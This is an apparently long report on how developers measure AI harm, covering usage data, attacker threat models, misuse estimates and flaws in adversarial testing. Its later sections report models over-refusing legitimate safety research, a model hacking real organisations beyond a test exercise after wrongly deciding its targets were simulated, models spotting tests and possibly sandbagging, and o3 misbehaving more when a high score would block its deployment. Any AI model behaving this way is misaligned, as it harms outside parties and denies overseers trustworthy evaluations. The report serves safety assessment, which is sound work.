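A 2026 test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), gives some support to this. ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Its average urgency rating might look about right because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. However, the test used written cases and no members of the public, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format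 of such tests affects how often models appear to fail.

A better-designed chatbot may also avoid some of the trouble that people had in the UK trial. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which Google's system interviewed patients, so they didn't have to work out which symptoms to mention. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six conversations. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. The study is encouraging evidence about a supervised system in a clinic, but it provides little evidence about people using a general chatbot alone at home.

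### Use changes, and so does the product

Usage records go out of date quickly, because a new tool can change the results even if people keep asking the same questions.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, gave GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions from two published tests of bias and safety, through both the ChatGPT website and the API, with web search on and off. Turning on search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and on one of the tests it reversed whether the website or the API did better. Test questions like these can't provide a harm rate for real use, but the results show that a developer who adds web search should not assume that a harm rate measured earlier still applies.

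A new model can also do things that the old one could not. OpenAI built a model to work on its own for very long periods and gave a limited group inside the company monitored access to it. The model showed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. Conversations with earlier chatbots would have been a poor guide to how this model would behave, because few resembled the long tasks people were now giving it.

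Even when developers see use change, they may not know why. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It rose partly because people talked more about high-risk subjects such as relationships, but it also rose within those subjects.

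New Claude models came out at about the same time as the sharp increase, so they may have become worse in this respect. But users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The data could not separate these explanations. Anthropic could try to fix the rise through training if the models caused it, but there might be nothing to fix if the raters changed.

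### How far can a developer break the average down?

Developers can avoid many of these problems by reporting rates for different kinds of use alongside the average. A developer already knows how long each conversation lasted, which product it took place in and which tools were on, so it can break down rates by these without learning anything more about its users. It can also classify conversations by subject, as Sharma and colleagues did. Time of day may be worth including because a sample from office hours would contain too few questions about personal symptoms and emotional health. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which these questions became more common in the evening.

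Small groups are harder to study. A random sample of 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users would include only about 70 with signs of psychosis or mania. If the model failed 1% of them, the sample would probably contain one failure or none. The developer therefore has to search for conversations with such users, study many more of them than a random sample would include, and then weight the results by how common these conversations are. The search depends on a classifier, so its mistakes about who belongs in the group will affect the group's measured failure rate.

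Privacy limits what a developer should look for. To report how well a chatbot treats people with psychosis, the developer has to label some users as possibly psychotic, which creates a sensitive record they never asked for. EU data-protection law places special restrictions on health data for this kind of reason. Sharma and colleagues used software that groups and summarises conversations without showing researchers the originals. For privacy reasons, they examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. They also had to use rated conversations to study change over a year, because Anthropic keeps those longer than ordinary ones.

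Developers never receive some of the necessary information. Few people tell a chatbot their income, their medical history and whether they have anyone to turn to, yet Kempermann and colleagues found that such details can change an answer's rating from safe to unsafe. People who opt out of data sharing are missing from both the analysis and deployment simulations, and they may differ from everyone else in ways that matter.

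Outside researchers usually see even less. Kempermann and colleagues suggest that users could donate their conversations, though volunteers may not be typical. They also point to the Digital Services Act, which could give approved researchers access to individual users' interactions if regulators designated a chatbot as a very large search engine. Researchers could then follow a person across conversations, but they still wouldn't see what happened outside the chat. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice to stay at home with chest pain may never open the app again, and the log will end with a polite and apparently harmless reply.

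## How strong and how likely an attacker should an assessment assume?

Determined attackers are rare in records of ordinary use, and they try to look like other users. Security engineers therefore start by describing an attacker and then work out what that attacker could do. An assessor who uses this method must decide how capable an attacker to assume and, to estimate expected harm, how many such attackers to expect.

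### Describing an attacker

A threat model is most useful when it is specific enough for two teams to build roughly the same test from it. The three invented attackers below might all use the same AI model.

| | Lone fraudster | Extortion gang | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Many small scams | One large ransom | A new weapon |
| Knowledge | How victims react to messages | Corporate networks | Advanced biology |
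| Access | One free account | Many paid accounts with coding tools | The model's weights |
| Skill with AI | Copies other people's prompts | Builds its own tools | Retrains models |
| Money | $100 | $1 million | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Time | An evening | Several months | Years |

A filter that stops the fraudster may only delay the gang, and it won't affect the laboratory, which can run the model without it. The attacker may also not be a customer. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) includes among attackers people who plant malicious text in an email that someone else's AI assistant will read. A team that tests only what malicious customers can do would miss these attacks.

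Developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent, according to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, with several levels for each. The developer would fix the profile before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise, a developer with a worrying result could decide afterwards that its testers had been more skilled than any realistic attacker. Zhang's list leaves out attackers' goals and access, so an assessor would have to add them.

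The amount spent on running a model can change its test result considerably. Anterola and colleagues report that two models from April 2026 completed a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million had improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that tests with a small budget therefore implicitly assumes an attacker with little money.

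Some safety engineers doubt that threat modelling is the right method for these assessments. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that security engineers use it to protect a system from its surroundings, while many of the harms people worry about are ones the AI system does to the world. Khlaaf thinks safety engineering methods may suit those harms better. Misuse involves both kinds of harm, since an attacker first gets past the model's safeguards and then uses its output against someone else. A threat model covers the attacker's side well, but the assessor still has to work out what happens to the victim. For example, a convincing scam message does no financial damage if the victim's bank blocks the payment.

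### Assume the attacker knows the design

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military codes, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, as long as the key stays secret. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a whole cipher system might take years. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle far beyond codes, because designs leak, employees change jobs, and attackers can learn a lot by probing a system.

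For an AI service, the principle means assuming that attackers know which filters it uses, what those filters look for and roughly how they work. If a filter works only because nobody has studied it yet, an assessor shouldn't count on it for long. The developer doesn't have to publish the design, and secrecy may still slow attackers down. But if a red team starts out knowing nothing about the safeguards, its results partly reflect how long it takes to learn about them.

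The comparison with ciphers is limited because refusal training has no key. A password or an identity check separates people who are allowed in from people who are not. A model's decision to refuse usually depends only on the request and its context, and an attacker can choose both.

Attackers can provide inputs "deliberately designed to provoke unexpected behavior", as Rescorla puts it, which is also why security engineers don't average over ordinary users. Suppose a flaw appears in one of every 10 million ordinary messages. The average failure rate is 0.00001%, and a developer might reasonably ignore it. But for someone who works out what triggers the flaw, the failure rate is close to 100%, and they can share the method with others.

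### Where to stop

If an assessment assumes an attacker with unlimited means, a chatbot with excellent filters and a chatbot with none will both fail every time, so the result can't help the developer choose between them. Rescorla considers it already impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, partly because they can switch to models with public weights, and advises policymakers to focus on the effects of misuse.

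The strongest attackers may gain the least from a model. A state with a long-established weapons programme already employs specialists, so the model may add little to what the state can do. But states vary, and Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. An assessor should therefore look for the attackers the model helps most, who may be far from the strongest.

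Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem, since no power station can be expected to hold off an army. They set a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a site's defences must withstand. The US version includes a well-trained armed group with explosives and help from an insider, as well as vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the details secret, including the size of the group. It stages mock attacks at each power station at least once every three years. Under a separate rule, operators don't have to defend against enemies of the United States, such as a foreign military.

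The design basis threat thus determines both how strong the defences must be and who is responsible for stopping which attackers. The operator deals with attackers up to the limit, and the government deals with stronger ones. The EU Code sets a similar limit through the attacker it specifies for the theft of model weights, but it is much less clear who should deal with chatbot misuse by anyone stronger than the developer assumed.

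The people who set such a limit may come under pressure to lower it. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office examined how the nuclear regulator had revised its design basis threat after the attacks of September 2001. The regulator had removed some weapons from the draft after the industry objected. The auditors said this made it appear that the regulator had considered what companies could reasonably defend against instead of what terrorists might do. An AI developer that writes its own threat model has at least as strong an incentive to assume a weak attacker.

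### Is misuse possible, useful and happening?

An assessment can specify an attacker to test against without showing whether anyone like that exists or would bother to use AI. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence on this into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarised the stages for policymakers.

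Plausibility is about whether a system can do something harmful at all. Red-teamers try to make it happen, and one success may be enough to show that it can. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result drew policymakers' attention, but the exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so it could not show whether the chatbots had made anyone more dangerous.

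Performance means how well the system does the job, including its reliability, cost and ease of use, and whether it improves on other tools. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that someone could use AI to fake public opinion. Even a good experiment can't show directly what a real propaganda agency would do with a new model, because researchers can't ethically give it one.

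Assessors who study observed use look at what form misuse takes, who is behind it and how often it happens. Any of these can differ from what experts expected. Terrorists expected to ask for help with chemistry might instead ask for help with planning and logistics. Goldstein and Sastry give an example from the 1980s, when US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

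Each stage provides evidence for a different part of the expected-harm calculation. A plausibility test can show that the chance of success is above zero. Performance tests roughly indicate how large that chance is and how much of it is due to AI. Only observed use provides direct evidence about the number of attempts, and before release that evidence has to come from earlier models. None of the stages measures severity, which CSET leaves to separate research.

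### Putting numbers on attackers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a paper led by the research organisation SaferAI, estimates four factors and multiplies them to get the annual harm from each kind of attack. Its most carefully studied case is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. It assumes a gang of about ten people with about $1 million, and a typical victim with 75 to 250 employees. The paper first estimates the risk without AI. In that estimate, the number of such gangs alone is uncertain by a factor of 40, from 1 (the 5th percentile) to 40 (the 95th), with 10 most likely.

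To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers split it into steps, all of which must succeed. Without AI, four of the steps have success rates of about 70%, 65%, 80% and 30%, which multiply to about 11% before counting the other steps. Small improvements to each step therefore compound. If AI raised each of the four rates by a tenth, so that 70% became 77%, the combined chance would rise by 46%, to about 16%.

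Nobody has data that directly link a model's test scores to crime, so nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change as AI models solved harder hacking tasks. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The researchers drew many random values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

This takes experts weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios an AI model simulated the experts. The researchers compared the two methods on small-company ransomware. The AI's estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones, but it gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the AI's. If the same bias affected the other scenarios, their results are far too low. In two of those scenarios,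 the estimated risk fell when attackers used AI, partly because the simulated experts thought the tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average.

The calculation also assumes that attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities and that defenders don't respond. It is therefore more useful for finding out which assumption matters most, and for showing two experts who disagree where their estimates differ, than for its exact figures.

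Anterola and colleagues try to estimate the cost of all cybercrime, starting from a worldwide figure of about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024. The two figures cover different places and kinds of cost, but they show how much lower an estimate based only on reported crime could be.

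For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they estimate that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require the developer to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if anyone could use the model through the developer's servers. This implies that such open access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. If the starting figure were $100 billion or $1 trillion, the same calculation would give roughly $13 billion or $133 billion. Even this range is too narrow, because the attack volumes and success rates are also guesses. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to give any figure.

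### Attackers who react

Terrorism experts had already argued over similar formulas. After 2001, US officials often scored risks to infrastructure as threat × vulnerability × consequence, meaning the chance of an attack, the chance it succeeds and the damage it does. The AI models above have the same structure, with the number of attackers and attempts in place of threat.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that terrorists choose their targets using what they know, including about the defences. Unlike a flood, an attacker may switch to another town because the first one built a wall. The chance of each attack therefore isn't a fixed number that the defender can multiply by. A National Academies review of the US Department of Homeland Security's methods cited Cox's paper when it warned that pitfalls in risk analysis can sometimes invalidate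 the results.

Cox also complained that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms. Suppose half of all attackers are experts, who succeed 60% of the time and do $10 million of damage per success, and half are amateurs, who succeed 2% of the time and do $100,000. Multiplying the average chance of success (31%) by the average damage ($5.05 million) gives about $1.6 million per attempt. But the true average is about $3 million, because the attackers who succeed most often also do the most damage. The SaferAI researchers reduce this problem by modelling different classes of attacker separately.

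Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended expected losses as a useful first indicator. They argued that all probabilities, for terrorists and storms alike, depend on what the analyst knows. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker can read the analysis and change plans in response. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who reads the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The attacker would then choose the third, and the ranking would be wrong because the attacker had responded to it.

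Past data can mislead even when the attacker never sees the analysis. Brown and Cox give a hypothetical record of successful attacks:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Method B works better for both groups, and method A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push attackers towards B, a larger share of attacks will succeed. An AI developer could make the same mistake when reading its logs if skilled attackers preferred one of its products.

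Thousands of small fraudsters mostly act independently and out of habit, so last month's numbers may be a good guide to next month's. Cox's objection is much stronger for a few well-funded teams that study the defences before they act, and worst-case assessments are usually about such teams.

### Planning for attackers who adapt

Cox recommends game-theory models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. Suppose attackers make 90% of their attempts through a developer's chat app, where 30% succeed, and 10% through its coding tool, where 20% succeed. The developer has enough reviewers to cut the success rate to 10% in the app alone, 5% in the tool alone, or 15% in both.

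If attackers never changed their habits, the developer would do best to concentrate its reviewers on the app, which would hold attackers' overall success rate to 11%. But attackers who noticed would move to the coding tool, where 20% of attempts still succeed. If the developer divides its reviewers between the two, at most 15% of attempts succeed wherever attackers go. A developer using the game model would therefore divide its reviewers, while one relying on last month's habits would concentrate them on the app.

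A model like this needs assumptions about what attackers want, what they notice and which options they have. Real attackers don't always find the best option, and some keep using a method that has stopped working, so the predicted response is closer to a cautious assumption than a forecast.

When the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of attack probabilities instead of a single estimate. In their example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from B to 100,000, or divide the budget and cut the deaths from either plan to 200,000. The best choice depends on what the attacker can find out in advance. Their assumptions lead to these expected deaths:

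| What the attacker can check first | Defend against B only | Divide the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who assumes that the attacker can't check anything will spend the whole budget on B. A defender who isn't sure should probably divide it, because the worst result is then 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000. This approach still depends on which possibilities the defender includes. If they include every imaginable attacker, the defender is again planning for an unlimited one.

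Frequent updating is a simpler response, and AI risk models need it anyway. The SaferAI researchers linked many of their estimates to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges on which a leading model scored 55% in late 2025. By July 2026, the top score was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues. Assessors can no longer use that test to tell the strongest models apart, so updating the risk estimates requires harder tests as well as newer scores. Updating also works only if the early harm is tolerable and the developer can still change something, which it largely can't once people have downloaded a model's weights.

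### What companies catch

Much of the evidence for such updates comes from AI companies. Those that run models on their own servers can look for misuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on some of the operations they have found and stopped.

In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used its coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but also found that the model often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, which hindered the attackers. The case is evidence on all three aspects of observed use: the application was espionage, the actor was apparently a state-backed group, and there was at least one such campaign. It also suggests that a threat model shouldn't assume an attack on 30 organisations needs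 a large staff.

A report of this kind can usually establish only that something happened at least once, not how often. Goldstein and Sastry warn of selection effects when people try to hide their activity. Suppose a company finds 40 scam operations and 5 espionage operations in a year. If it catches 80% of the scammers but only 5% of the spies, there were really 50 scam operations and 100 espionage operations. The published counts would make scams look more common than espionage when the opposite was true, and they would be most misleading about the most skilled attackers.

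Trends have the same weakness, because if the company doubles its detection rate, its count will double even if misuse stays the same. A company with poor monitoring may also appear to have the safest product. The share of rule-breaking requests in Anthropic's 2026 analysis of election conversations likewise depends on how well Anthropic's software recognises them.

A company can partly correct for this by comparing independent ways of finding misuse, as ecologists do when they estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose automated monitoring finds 60 malicious operations and outside investigators report 30, with 15 on both lists. The monitoring caught half of the operations that the investigators found. If it also caught half of all operations, then its 60 imply a total of about 120, although the two lists together contain only 75. That estimate will be too low if operations that evade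 the monitoring also tend to escape outside investigators, which is probably true of operations run by careful, well-funded attackers.

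## When do adversarial tests give the wrong picture?

Developers can imitate skilled attackers even when they don't know how many there are. They collect hostile prompts, put a model in situations that encourage misbehavior, or remove its safeguards and measure how much it could help someone do harm. These adversarial tests find failures that a sample of ordinary traffic would almost never contain. But people easily misread the results, for instance by treating the failure rate on hostile prompts as the failure rate in everyday use. Some adversarial tests also make a model look safer than it is.

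### How far test prompts are from real ones

AdvBench and HarmBench are widely used sets of 520 and 400 hostile prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The paper scores the similarity of prompts in two ways, by the words they share and by a small neural network's estimate of how close their meanings are. Identical texts score 1 on both scales.

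Prompts within each benchmark had similarity scores of 0.18 or 0.19 with one another, but less than 0.06 with the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as they were from the real queries, so using both does not bring a developer's tests closer to ordinary use.

The ratio is less surprising than it sounds, because questions about any single subject, such as recipes, would probably also resemble each other more than they resemble chatbot traffic as a whole. Still, the comparison confirms that a failure rate on AdvBench does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

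Adversarial tests can overstate or understate how often a model fails in real use. GPT-5.4 failed far more often on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts about sexual content than it did in real use. But a model can also pass a test perfectly and fail constantly on requests that the test hardly covers. For example, a model with a perfect score on a benchmark of blunt English requests could still help everyone who asks politely, indirectly or in Portuguese. Changing only the language can change the score. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026), a set of hostile prompts based on laws and policies about AI, scores models from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 on the English prompts but 0.53 across four languages.

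Kaur compares hostile benchmarks with LMSYS-Chat-1M, which mostly contains ordinary use, but designers want these benchmarks to be far from ordinary use. A security team would rather know how far a benchmark is from real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic. Researchers have gathered attack prompts that people shared online, but these collections don't show how often anyone uses each prompt. Developers could compare their benchmarks with the misuse they have caught on their own services, but that misuse comes from the attackers who were easiest to catch.

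### When the model recognises the test

Even a perfectly chosen prompt can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model might exploit it by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities or by acting more cooperatively than it otherwise would.

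Most tests are easy for a model to spot. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full records of its own past runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The tests ranged from competition mathematics to scenarios designed to catch a model deceiving its overseers. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

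A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while the test is running. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend) in 26.8% of the runs designed to catch deception and similar scheming. The figure was 1.2% in tests that tempt a model to cheat at its task, and 0.018% in real conversations. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

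A model may behave better when it thinks someone is grading it, but a UK AISI test in July 2026 produced the opposite problem. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers left the model's internet access on, which was their normal practice at the time, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

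*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

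The behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs (21%), but that rate is a poor guide to how often the public would see it, because the task called for hacking and the safeguards were off. The runs still matter, even though the model thought nobody was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it outside one. If it took 5.38% of real conversations for tests, as GPT-5.2 did when asked, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 5.4 million a day in which the model might think that nothing it did mattered.

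OpenAI researchers found no simple relationship between reasoning about tests and behaving well. In March 2026, they described how an earlier model, o3, had reasoned about graders and oversight during training. Between late training and release, this reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where o3 learned that a high score would stop its developer from deploying it, the reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

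The improvement in the first test may be less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers couldn't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its reasoning about being graded.

An assessor therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that awareness always makes a model look better. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gave little or no indication of whether awareness of a test made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much. A judge using readings of the model's internal activity concluded that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three other recent Claude models.

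A test score can be misleading if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and 8% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 43% of test runs, the measured rate will be 5.4%, but the rate in real use, where it is almost never suspicious, will be close to 8%. For a model with the two rates swapped, the measured rate will be 4.6% and the real rate will be close to 2%. The two models get similar test results, but the first misbehaves about four times as often in real use. To tell them apart, a developer would have to run the same tasks with the signs of a test removed and compare the results.

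Replaying real conversations removes most of the signs that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the conversations in a deployment simulation as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. But this method is least useful for the main concerns of adversarial testers. Few past conversations give a model a good opportunity to sabotage its developer, so testers have to invent one, and the model is then more likely to see signs of a test.

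### Passing the tests everyone knows

Once someone publishes a set of hostile prompts, developers can train on it, either on purpose or because the prompts are in text they collected from the web. Their model or filter may then learn to recognise those particular prompts instead of the kind of harm they could lead to.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. Someone who chose a filter by its public score would have picked the one whose accuracy fell most on new prompts, among the filters with published results for both sets.

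Qwen3Guard may have done worse on the new prompts because it had memorised the public ones, but the two sets also differed in style. Many of the public prompts asked for something harmful in plain words, while many of the new ones presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. The new prompts might therefore be harder even for a filter that had seen neither set. Young acknowledges that the study can't separate these explanations, and that prompts written for the study may favour kinds of attack that its author expected to work.

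The two sets also had different proportions of harmful prompts, which exaggerates some of the falls in score. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless questions, which most filters rightly let through, whereas 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B dropped from 51.1% on the public set to 24.8% on the new one. But its published scores imply that it was about equally poor at catching harmful prompts in both sets, catching about 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. Qwen3Guard's scores imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones, so the different proportions don't explain its fall.

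Rewording prompts doesn't always change scores this much. *AIR-BENCH Live* used AI to rewrite prompts from 2024 in a more realistic style and tested 14 models on both versions. The average score on English prompts fell by only 0.06. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped by 0.20 and Kimi K2 by 0.19, while two models scored slightly higher on the new version. However, most of the rewriting was meant to make the prompts more realistic, so these small changes aren't good evidence about an attacker who keeps rewording a request until something works.

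Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some prompts private and control access to them, which would make direct training on the test much harder. But private prompts also become less informative with use, because each time a developer fixes the failures that a set revealed, the next score on that set partly reflects those fixes. Testers therefore need to keep adding new prompts and report results on old and new ones separately.

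### Does a high score mean that people can do harm?

The most capable models outperform experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. This suggests that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but it doesn't show that the amateur would succeed.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested how access to AI affects novices' laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked for up to eight weeks on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet without AI, and the rest to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off.

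Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the trial, forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it.

The participants' records suggest why the models' strong test scores didn't lead to success for the people using them. Experts write most benchmark questions, and they use the right technical terms and can recognise a bad answer, which the novices often couldn't do. On one task the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, and people with AI ordered the right ones no more often than people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn laboratory technique by watching someone. Bean and colleagues had found a similar gap between chatbots' medical knowledge and what their users managed to do with it.

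The trial leaves open whether AI made a difference. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, they pooled the results and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

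If the true figure is 1.4, expected harm from novices like these would rise by 40%, provided the number of attempts and the damage per success stayed the same. The trial can't show whether they would. The researchers paid people to take part, so they couldn't learn whether AI would encourage more people to try. They also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

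The age of the models is a more serious limitation. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, all three companies had released better models, and the researchers warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Comparable trials of 2026 models are hard to find. A developer can't use a trial of old models to dismiss a new model's high score, but the trial is a good reason not to report that score as a measure of how many people could now make a weapon. Developers can better use the score to decide which models need a trial.

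### The cost of overstating risk

If developers treat every alarming test result as a sign of likely harm, they will tighten their safeguards, and their models will refuse more legitimate requests, a problem known as over-refusal.

Qwen3Guard, the filter with the best overall score in Young's study, wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless prompts. On the hypothetical service with 99 million ordinary conversations and 10,000 attacks a day, a filter with that error rate would block about 8.7 million ordinary conversations a day. Even if it caught every attack, it would block about 870 harmless conversations per attack. A company would have to make the filter far less strict before using it on all its traffic, and the filter would then catch fewer attacks.

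Over-refusal can also hinder safety work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with legitimate safety research. These refusals would slow researchers down, and they weaken the test because it can't show whether a model would sabotage work it refuses to start.

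Many safety scores hide how often a model refuses harmless requests, because they count every refusal as a success. A model that refused everything would get a perfect 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, but only because filters on the companies' servers blocked every hostile prompt before it reached the model. Their scores are useful evidence of how the filters handle these prompts, but not of what the models would do if an attack got through or how many legitimate requests the filters block. To measure over-refusal, testers need harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as the 250 in XSTest.

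### Testing near each model's boundary

A test can also mislead when it is much too easy or too hard. If every model refuses a prompt, or every model complies, the prompt can't show which model is safer. Likewise, as Kaur points out, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models doesn't help distinguish them.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes testing each model mainly on prompts it handles correctly about half the time. These prompts lie near the boundary between the model's safe and unsafe behaviour. The method also tests for over-refusal, so a model passes by refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one.

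To compare models whose boundaries are in different places, the researchers needed a common scale. They gave each prompt to nine reference models up to 40 times, then estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each prompt that best fitted this formula:

**chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

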